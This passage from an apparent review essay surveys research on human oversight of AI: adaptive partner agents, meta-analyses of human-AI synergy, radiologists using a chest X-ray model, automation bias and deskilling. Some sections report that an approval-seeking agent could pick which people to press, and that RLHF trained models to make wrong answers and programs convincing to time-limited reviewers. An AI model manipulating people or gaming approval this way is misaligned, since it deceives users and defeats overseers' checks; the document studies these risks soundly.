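Adaptive partners may help people persist in a mistake. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can lower the score by adapting to a person with a poor strategy. This is their best explanation for why people liked it more than E3T but delivered fewer soups with it. Lou, Lu and colleagues similarly argue in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (2025), a review of research on such teams, that overly accommodating conversational AI can mislead users and create false confidence by telling them what they expect to hear.

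An agent that leads carries the opposite risk. In the worked example, suppose the agent has miscalculated and clockwise is three soups worse. A flexible person will follow it into the mistake 80% of the time on the first attempt, while a stubborn one will usually avoid it. The agent's estimate of flexibility helps it predict who will follow, but not who is right. If developers trained an agent to obtain approvals, it could use the same estimate to work out which people to press and how often.

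Reducing one of these risks can increase the other, so making agents adapt less would not solve both. A better safeguard is to measure results separately from satisfaction, because in Jha and colleagues' study the most popular partner was not the most productive. The agent should also make it obvious when and why it is trying to change the person's course. The games gave agents no way to do this, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would help.

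### Conditions for adapting well

Organisational psychologists have studied for decades how human teams adapt. Rico, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Building team effectiveness through adaptation*, argue that when a team's task changes, the members' shared understanding of the work may no longer fit the situation. Marvin's update is a variation on this, since the partner changed while the task stayed the same. *A stimulus-based model of the team adaptation process* (2025) criticises most research for grouping together the different demands that force teams to adapt. The *Overcooked* results support this criticism, because agents that coped well with new partners could fail completely in a new kitchen.

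In *Old Theories, New Teams* (2026), Nols, Ulfert and Gevers extended this theory to teams of people and autonomous agents. They propose four conditions that govern how such a team responds to changes in how its members depend on each other: predictability, observability, directability and plannability. The first three also appear in Coactive Design. Plannability, which they add, presumably concerns whether the partners can work out their next steps together. They offer propositions about each condition for others to test, so the framework is more a research programme than a set of findings.

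Predictability has the most support from the experiments described here. Bansal and colleagues changed which cases an AI got wrong, and people earned less until they learned the new pattern. This directly tested one kind of predictability, but the AI gave advice on unrelated objects, and the task involved no shared movement or planning.

The evidence on directability is indirect. People could influence the *Overcooked* agents only by moving, and they gave better ratings to agents that responded. Nobody compared the same agent with and without a way for the person to redirect it.

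Observability hardly varied, because both cooks could see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game can't adequately measure how well agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In its replacement, cooks see only nearby squares, so experiments could test the effect of observability. Plannability remains untested in these games because the players had no way to agree on a plan.

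Long-term adaptation is another gap in the research. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that few examined how teams form or how they improve over the long term. The sessions run by Strouse and Jha lasted about half an hour, and people changed partners every game. By contrast, a developer who works with the same coding agent for a year will go through several updates and form many habits, some of which will be out of date.

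## Experiments in which a person decides on AI advice

The workers who took Marvin's advice could not judge the objects themselves, but in most experiments on AI advice, people have some skill at the task and must weigh their own opinion against the AI's. Researchers can then compare the pair's performance with that of the person alone and the AI alone.

### What the meta-analysis found

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so they converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' g:

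g ≈ (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 means that the pair scored five points above the baseline. The full formula for g also corrects for small samples.

On average, the pair did worse than whichever party was better alone, with a g of -0.23 (95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07), or about two points lower on the ten-point scale. The pair did better than the person alone, with an average g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), or about six points higher. Advice therefore helped people on average, but leaving the task to the better party would have produced better results. The figure of 0.64 may be too high, because there were signs that studies in which AI helped were more likely to be published.

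The average g for synergy was +0.46 when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and -0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone, one of those colleagues, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

That may be true, but the split doesn't establish it, because the pair is compared with whichever party is better alone. When the person was better, the +0.46 is how much the advice helped. Advice improved people's results by even more (0.74) when the AI was better, but they still fell short of the AI.

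The results behind these averages also differed by type of task. About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks in which people chose from fixed options, and the average g for synergy in those tasks was -0.27. For tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19. The difference was statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creative tasks, and their average was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

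### Another look at the hotels and birds

The meta-analysis illustrates its explanation with the hotel reviews and bird pictures described earlier. People working with an AI that was right 73% of the time scored 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds, so there was synergy only on the birds. The original experiment, which Cabrera and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, suggests a different reason for the success with birds.

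The AI's answers in this experiment were scripted. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the other ten, which came from two difficult groups. When the items were birds, one group was two similar wrens and the other was two similar woodpeckers. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

One group worked without the AI, a second saw its answers, and a third saw its answers plus a note on each difficult item giving the AI's accuracy on items of that kind. The 69% and 90% in the meta-analysis appear to be the third group's scores, and only this group reliably beat people working alone. People who saw the AI's answers without the notes did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI.

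The people who achieved synergy on the birds had been told where the AI would fail. On the reviews, the notes didn't help people correct the AI's errors. The group given notes scored higher mainly because it followed the AI more often on ordinary reviews, where the AI was nearly always right.

The results of a third task, classifying satellite images, do not fit easily with Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation. People working alone were right about 90% of the time and outperformed the AI by more than they had on the birds, yet neither the AI nor the notes made a significant difference. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but being better than the AI evidently did not guarantee a large one.

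### Updates and disputes

The 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. It excludes tasks that require both a person and an AI, such as the drone crews' missions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, points out that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The 2026 update on generative AI, in which Vaccaro and colleagues used an almost entirely different set of studies, again found that pairs did worse than the better party alone, which suggests that the 2022 and 2023 results were not the start of an improvement. Removing the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall from -0.35 to -0.20.

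The update is less clear about people who are better than their AI. Pairs beat the person alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. In the second case, a pair achieves synergy if it beats the person alone, so the +0.46 found in 2024 may not hold for generative AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments were unfair to people. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave any participants feedback on whether their answers were right, and without that feedback people can hardly work out when the AI is wrong.

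The average g for synergy was 0.12 in conditions with such feedback and -0.17 in those without it. The difference is in the direction Berger and colleagues expected, but the evidence for it is tentative. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the tasks that came with feedback may have been easier to do jointly for other reasons. The objection still weakens any claim that people cannot use AI advice well. It is less reassuring about jobs in which people learn the right answer months later or never.

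A reviewer of an early draft also objected that institutions keep people in charge of high-stakes decisions mainly because they fear rare, serious errors, which a comparison of average performance doesn't capture. The objection appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. In the published version, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including if they prevent such errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. They suggest weighting errors by how serious they are.

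Weighting helps only if the errors occur in the experiment. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases, someone who judges 30 cases has about a 3% chance of seeing one. Most of these experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether people catch the errors that worry institutions most.

### Advice, consent and correction afterwards

Advice is only one of the arrangements on the ten-level scale. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared several forms of authority within one task. Each participant supervised four simulated drones looking for soldiers along possible supply routes. During a five-minute mission, the participant had to make sure every target was labeled correctly as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end they chose a route with no enemies on it.

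The drones found and photographed targets in all four conditions. In the manual condition, the person chose every label. In the advice condition, a message suggested a label, but the person still had to select it. In the consent condition, the label was already selected, and the person confirmed or changed it. In the "veto" condition, the drones labelled the targets and filed them as solved, and the person could reopen a file to change its label. The person could only correct labels after they were filed, so this condition is level 7 on the scale rather than a true veto.

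All 41 people in the analysis worked under all four conditions.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | "Veto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and "veto" were reliably better than the other two conditions for accuracy, workload and distress, but did not reliably differ from each other. The drones also made planned mistakes, mislabelling two targets in each mission and missing two others. People left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected in the "veto" condition. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other available evidence. Inattention may also explain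 it, since that condition did not require people to open the files.

The advice and consent conditions gave people the same information and the same final say. The only difference was that in the consent condition the menu was already set to the drone's answer. Accuracy was four points higher with the preset menu, and workload was lower. Better judgement is unlikely to explain the gain in accuracy, because the drones' labels were right about 92% of the time and anything that made people accept them more readily would raise the score. People could also use the time saved to look for missed targets.

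Ratings of trust did not differ reliably between the conditions. The researchers also treated photographs that people took themselves as a sign of distrust, and people took the most when they had advice. But a good supervisor would also take a photograph after noticing that a drone had missed someone. The researchers excluded six people whose trust ratings or photograph counts were far from the average, which removed some of the variation they wanted to study.

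Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent for identifying targets, which fits their results, at least for someone who handles about two dozen requests in five minutes and then stops. But the drones never flew a mission without a human operator, so the experiment cannot show whether any of these arrangements achieved synergy.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

Medicine offers a harder test because the people are experts and often know things the AI does not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

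The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gives a probability for each of several conditions. It is not given the patient's clinical history, which can strongly affect the diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results held when they defined the right answer in other ways.

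CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best statistical combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists could see CheXpert's predictions, their estimates were 18% closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when it showed with high confidence that a condition was absent, and hurt when the prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, but hurt those who would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong.

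### How the radiologists misweighed the predictions

Someone who reasons perfectly can't expect to do worse with more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a formula, which in simpler notation is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the chance that the patient is ill divided by the chance that they are not, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient were ill than if they were well. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the evidence includes only what the AI adds to what the reader has already seen.

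The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (b was smaller than d), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they had examined.

An invented example shows how the errors combine. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist looks at an X-ray and also estimates 20%. The AI predicts 50%. If this were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. But the prediction is based mostly on a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives 27%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and sets b at 0.5 multiplies the odds by the square root of four, or two, and ends up at 33%, which is too close to the AI's prediction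 even though the radiologist gave the AI too little weight.

Now suppose the AI is confident and says 1.5%. Treated as independent evidence, this would divide the odds by 16. Allowing for the overlap, it should divide them by eight, which would take the radiologist from 20% down to 3%. With the same habits as before, the radiologist goes down only to 6%, which is too high but closer to the truth than 20%. The real radiologists also got closer to the truth when the AI was confident that a patient was healthy.

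Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make its advice harmful, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction without overshooting. The advice can do harm when radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own. A hospital that told its radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some readings worse. Radiologists would need to know how much of the prediction came from information they didn't already have, and a percentage alone doesn't show that.

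The setting was fairly realistic. The participants routinely work remotely on similar screens and were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who originally read the same X-rays. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. But the result depends on an AI that gives only numbers. A language model can discuss a case with a doctor and use the clinical history, so doctors who consult one may benefit more, or may find its mistakes harder to resist.

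### Explanations and stated confidence

The 2024 meta-analysis found that having an AI explain its answers, an obvious way to help people tell when to trust it, had no reliable effect on synergy or augmentation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) interprets earlier evidence as suggesting that explanations do not reduce over-reliance and may increase it. An explanation takes time to read, and a plausible one can make a wrong answer more convincing.

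The 2026 update is more favourable to explanations, as people gained more from AI that gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features like this without adjusting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many other ways.

Feedback could account for some of the conflict. When Berger and colleagues looked only at conditions with explanations, the average g for synergy was 0.30 if people also learned the right answers and -0.31 if they did not. An explanation may well be more useful to someone who has seen which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the true average for that combination could still be zero. Feedback also requires somebody to establish the right answers, which is expensive in medicine and sometimes impossible.

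Showing people the AI's confidence did not reliably help either in the 2024 meta-analysis. The radiologists saw every prediction as a probability, and the middling ones still made their judgements worse. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts with an AI's help put in less effort when the AI was confident. Participants also gave its predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they doubted the AI.

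Displaying the AI's confidence therefore affects how closely people look as well as what they conclude. Looking less closely is sensible if that confidence is justified, but if the AI is confidently wrong, the person may be paying the least attention when the final decision depends on them.

The notes in the bird experiment were more useful than a general confidence figure because they identified the kind of item the AI got wrong. Such notes take little effort to write, but a developer has to find the weakness first.

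### Making the person think first

Another approach is to make people commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. One reviewer of the meta-analysis cited research reporting that such measures, known as cognitive forcing, can reduce over-reliance.

By the override rule, people who rely less on the AI and override it more can become less accurate, and with a strong AI they may well do so. The radiologists were already giving the AI too little weight, and people who have written down an answer may be reluctant to change it.

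In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then assessed the same patients again with it. The researchers wanted to compare each radiologist's estimates for the same patient, but they could not separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look. Their main conclusion, that seeing the AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, still held when they accounted for order. This gives little reason to expect that asking for the human opinion first would have solved the problem.

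A separate first reading would certainly take extra time. The radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, and the AI made them about 4% slower even without such a reading. If a hospital required one, its doctors would spend the extra time on every patient, including the many for whom the doctor and the AI agree.

### Dividing the work in advance

An organisation can give the person and the AI the parts of a task that each does better, instead of having both judge everything. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was g = 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from -0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could have been a substantial loss. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour showed more synergy than the others (p = 0.031). This association is promising,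 but it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

Cases can also be divided between the AI and the person. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, the accuracy of each arrangement and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and rarely used a radiologist with AI assistance. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, the policy would have sent many more cases to radiologists with AI assistance, so better training might change which policy is best.

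The fact-checking study reached a similar conclusion. The best policy let the AI decide the claims it was confident about and sent the rest to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the claims. The plan for a second round of the experiment, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants. The study's method accurately predicted the results of policies it had not been fitted to. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* cautions that the method's central assumption usually fails when the person and the AI rely on overlapping information, as they do with an X-ray.

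These invented figures for 1,000 claims show why dividing them can work so well. The AI is confident about 600 and unsure about 400.

| Who decides | Right on the 600 | Right on the 400 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 450 | 280 | 730 |
| AI alone | 570 | 220 | 790 |
| Person with AI advice on every claim | 500 | 284 | 784 |
| AI decides the 600, person alone decides the 400 | 570 | 280 | 850 |
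| AI decides the 600, person with advice decides the 400 | 570 | 284 | 854 |

People who get AI advice on every claim do better than people working alone but slightly worse than the AI alone, which is the usual pattern in the meta-analyses. Dividing the claims between the person and the AI works much better than leaving them all to either one, even if the person never sees a prediction. Most of the gain comes from preventing people from overruling the AI where it is strong.

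The drawback of this division is that nobody checks the 30 claims that the AI gets wrong with confidence. Suppose that people reviewing all 600 would have corrected 15 of those errors and introduced 85 of their own. Letting the AI decide would then produce 70 more right answers, but the 15 errors would go uncorrected. If one of them is a false claim about a drug overdose, the division could do more harm than good despite its higher score. This is the reviewer's objection, and an organisation can answer it only by finding out which errors its people catch.

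Dividing cases between a person and an AI also changes what final authority means. The person still decides which cases the AI may settle by itself, and can withdraw that permission, but no longer decides each case. The arrangement depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy, and that confidence may be misleading on cases unlike those it learned from.

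## Experiments on unfamiliar cases and on outputs that are hard to check

If an AI's confidence is misleading on unfamiliar cases, the person with final authority is the obvious one to notice that its answers may be wrong. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by training an AI on one kind of case and then having people work with it on another.

### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

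Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, suspected that earlier experiments had given the AI an unfair advantage. Researchers usually test an AI on a random sample of the data they trained it on, so the test includes no unfamiliar kinds of cases, and a person has little to add.

Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment did three kinds of task. They predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a person had, based on a short online biography. The researchers trained simple models only on defendants in their mid-twenties or older and on biographies of at least 281 characters. They then tested the models both on similar cases and on younger defendants and shorter biographies.

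For each task they recruited 1,296 people online, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. A sixth of them never saw the AI. Their results give the baseline for people alone:

| Task | Person, familiar | AI, familiar | Person, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
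| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People with AI help did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in every task. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, and some groups scored slightly higher than the AI in the two tasks about defendants, though none of these differences was statistically significant. In the professions task, people still did clearly worse than the AI on unfamiliar cases.

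Much of the narrowing in the gap comes from the AI getting worse, rather than from people correcting its mistakes. In the pretrial release task, people who never saw the AI also scored slightly higher than it did on young defendants. The group that beat the AI by the most had practised with its explanations and then judged the cases without help.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often people gave the same answer as the AI. In the pretrial release task, agreement was about ten percentage points lower on young defendants, and people were less likely to share the AI's mistakes. The same drop appeared among people who could not see the AI's predictions, so the drop alone doesn't show that people noticed the AI was doing worse. In the reoffending task, agreement fell reliably in only one of the three groups that saw predictions while deciding.

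In the professions task, people agreed with the AI slightly more on the short biographies, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the AI because the short texts left them unsure. If so, they lacked confidence more than ability, because people working alone did better on the short biographies than on the long ones. The extra agreement did little harm, since most of it was with correct predictions.

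Chiang and Yin (2021) studied the same problem in *You'd Better Stop!* and found that people relied on the AI more on unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) calls this result surprising. It is less surprising if unfamiliar cases are also hard for the person, who then has less reason to trust their own answer. People can treat a case's difficulty as a warning about the AI only if they realise that the case is difficult for the AI too.

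### How people judge an AI without feedback

People who approve an AI's outputs often never learn whether the AI was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people in this position judge a model by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident.

This rule is sensible if the AI is about as accurate on those cases as on the rest, but that stops being true in novel conditions. A developer who has agreed with a coding agent about forty routine commands has some evidence of the agent's reliability on routine commands. The forty-first may involve a kind of database that is new to both, and the earlier agreement is then a poor guide.

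People don't always use the knowledge they have. The 175 adults in *Misplaced Trust* (2020) tended to trust wrong recommendations on tasks that people usually got right on their own. This happened even when they knew a lot about machine learning or had information that the system's recommendation was uncertain.

More recent experiments distinguish a general readiness to follow the AI from the ability to tell its good advice from bad. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), non-experts did an art task and professionals did a dermatology task, both with AI advice that was sometimes misleading. When it was misleading, the advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% in art and from 51% to 44% in dermatology.

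When the AI was wrong, professionals who had the right answer kept it about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the art participants. But when the AI was right, professionals who had the wrong answer accepted the correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31%. The two groups differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but within the art task, people who did better against misleading advice also tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the advice was correct. Some of their apparent good judgement was probably just reluctance to follow the AI.

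In the same research, the quality of the AI's advice changed partway through. Accuracy fell sharply, then partly recovered as people adapted. That is reassuring for jobs with many small decisions, but less so for jobs where one bad command could delete a database before people have had a chance to adapt.

Software that weighs human and AI opinions would not necessarily do better. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula for combining human and AI predictions on all topics but one and tested it on the topic left out. On some topics the formula did as well or nearly as well as one fitted to that topic, and on one set of questions about prices it did better. The researchers conclude that the relationship between human and AI predictions can vary in ways that are hard to anticipate.

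### The ironies of automation

The people in these experiments did the task throughout, but in many jobs the AI does most of the work and the person steps in only when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this can leave people badly prepared.

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator also has to watch the machine, which is tiring, and take over when it fails. But someone who only watches gets less practice, and may not know what has been happening when they have to step in. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, even though the machine seems to have made their job easier.

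Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans a year, of which 50 are difficult, and her hospital lets an AI handle the other 950. She now reads about one scan a week and no longer sees the ordinary scans that taught her what a difficult one looks like. Her recorded accuracy will also fall, even if she is as good as ever, because she no longer reads the easy cases.

The evidence that people lose awareness is fairly strong. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that identified conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked by hand.

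Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people performed better and had a lower workload while the automation worked, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when it failed. These problems were most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began choosing the action. This supports the earlier advice to automate the first stages of a task heavily and leave the choice to a person. It also means that a coding agent is in the riskier category if it chooses the commands and the user only approves them. The experiments predate today's AI, however, and people might find it easier to take over from a system that can explain what it was doing.

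A failure can also change how people treat the machine afterwards. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 54 people played two rounds of a game, moving boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. Either partner could carry light boxes alone, heavy boxes needed both, and medium boxes were very slow to carry alone. For half the participants, the robot failed in the second round.

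Those participants trusted and liked the robot less and became less trustworthy partners. The researchers define trustworthiness as a mixture of ability, goodwill and integrity, so a less trustworthy person might ignore the robot's calls for help. But every box earned the same points and time was short, so leaving the heavy boxes and carrying light ones alone was a reasonable response to a clumsy robot. A supervisor who has just seen an AI fail may similarly be right to stop using it, or may reject help that they now need more.

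### Finding polyps after working with AI

Loss of skill is the hardest step to test because it should take longer than a single laboratory session. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths such as polyps in the bowel. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021.

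The researchers compared only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

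The main objection is that the study was a comparison of two periods rather than an experiment. It had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so changes in the patients, the workload or how the centres organised their lists could have caused some or all of the fall. The study also included few doctors, and three months seems a short time for people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill.

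A change of habit, which would happen faster than a loss of skill, may explain the missed adenomas. A doctor used to seeing a marker around each polyp might search the screen less carefully when there is no marker. A few weeks without AI might reverse that habit, whereas lost skill would require retraining. The figures can't separate the two explanations, but a hospital needs to know which is right to choose a remedy.

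The study measured doctors working without the AI, so it did not show whether they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, the skill that final authority requires. Doctors who found fewer growths alone would probably also be worse at noticing the ones the AI missed, but the six-point drop is not an estimate of that loss.

### Automation bias is different from inattention

Approvers can let a mistake through because they never looked at the evidence. Researchers usually call this inattention "complacency" when the machine seems reliable. Approvers can also look at the evidence and believe the machine anyway, which is automation bias.

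Suppose the coding agent proposes to delete a table and describes it as unused, but the screen also shows that somebody added records to it last night. If the developer approves the deletion, the log records the same approval whether they didn't read that line, which is inattention, or read it and assumed the agent had taken it into account, which is automation bias.

In simulators, pilots have both acted on false automated alerts and missed malfunctions while relying on automated monitoring. In one experiment, an automated alert falsely told pilots to shut down an engine, and all of them did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine because of such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. They had noticed the alert, so inattention to the machine doesn't explain the mistake. In a 2001 experiment, pilots detected fewer malfunctions when a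 system monitored the engines and alerted the crew than when they monitored the engines themselves, probably because they had stopped checking.

In research on pilots, the presence of another crew member did not reduce automation bias. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce it in one study. Complacency also falls sharply when a machine's reliability varies over time, but a hospital would not accept an AI that failed more often to keep its doctors attentive.

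Remedies for inattention include fewer requests, shorter shifts and a screen that displays the important line prominently. None of these helps a developer who has read the line and still defers to the agent. That developer needs a reason to trust their own evidence, such as knowing that the agent has no access to information about who uses a database table.

People also don't always show automation bias when they use AI. The radiologists, for example, gave too little weight to the chest X-ray model.

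### Predictable and legible motion

Instead of changing the approver, designers can make the AI's behaviour easier to judge. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) addresses part of this problem by separating two properties that designers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

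Moving predictably can conflict with revealing the goal early. Suppose two cups stand side by side on a table and a robot reaches for the left one. The most predictable path is a straight line, but for most of the way that line could lead to either cup. A path that swings out to the left reveals the goal much sooner, although it looks odd to someone who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

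Dragan and colleagues score legibility by the probability that an observer would give to the true goal at each moment, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = sum of (weight × probability of the true goal) / sum of weights

In this invented example, an observer watches at four moments with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Path | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
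| Straight | 50% | 55% | 70% | 95% | 0.60 |
| Swings left | 70% | 85% | 95% | 99% | 0.82 |

By the end of either path, the observer is almost certain which cup the robot has chosen, but someone watching the second path could stop the robot early if it had chosen the wrong one. The swing takes a little extra time, and too large a swing would confuse people again.

A coding agent can have the same problem. It may begin by listing tables and checking its permissions whether it intends to tidy up temporary files or rebuild the whole database. After a month of tidying, the developer finds these steps predictable but can't tell from them when the goal has changed. A more legible agent would name the table it means to delete before doing anything else. The developer would still have to know whether deleting that table is a mistake, which the agent's actions alone can't show.

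### Answers that are easy to approve

Written answers add another difficulty, because developers often train language models on human approval. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones in the time they have, the training rewards answers for seeming right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. The model answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, both before and after this training, and people had a few minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.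 Some of the wrong programs passed the simple tests that a person would be likely to run.

A hypothetical example shows how a change of that size makes approval less reliable. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a reviewer approves 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the approved answers are right. After training, the model still gets 50 right, and the reviewer still approves 45 of those but now approves 32 of the wrong answers. A company that counted approvals would conclude that the model had improved, because they rose from 65 to 77, but only 58% of the approved answers are now right.

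In the same year, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train for the opposite result in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A strong model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and a much smaller model learned to judge whether the solutions were correct. The researchers rewarded the strong model in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in others for wrong solutions that convinced it. The wrong solutions gave the small model practice at spotting convincing mistakes.

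As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions the model wrote when it was trying to be correct, but worse at judging the deliberately misleading ones. The model also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. This tradeoff could still be worthwhile for a person with final authority, because they can catch more of the remaining mistakes.

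Both experiments used models that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The incentive that Wen and colleagues identified remains wherever developers reward models for human approval and people can't check the outputs properly. The remedy applies in fewer cases because it depended on problems whose answers the researchers already knew. In novel conditions, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so developers can't reward the model for giving them.

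Later work on how to display AI advice is less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four displays for an AI that draws on more than one kind of input. One showed only the AI's overall advice, and the others added separate advice based on each input, an explanation, or both. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9% when they saw everything.

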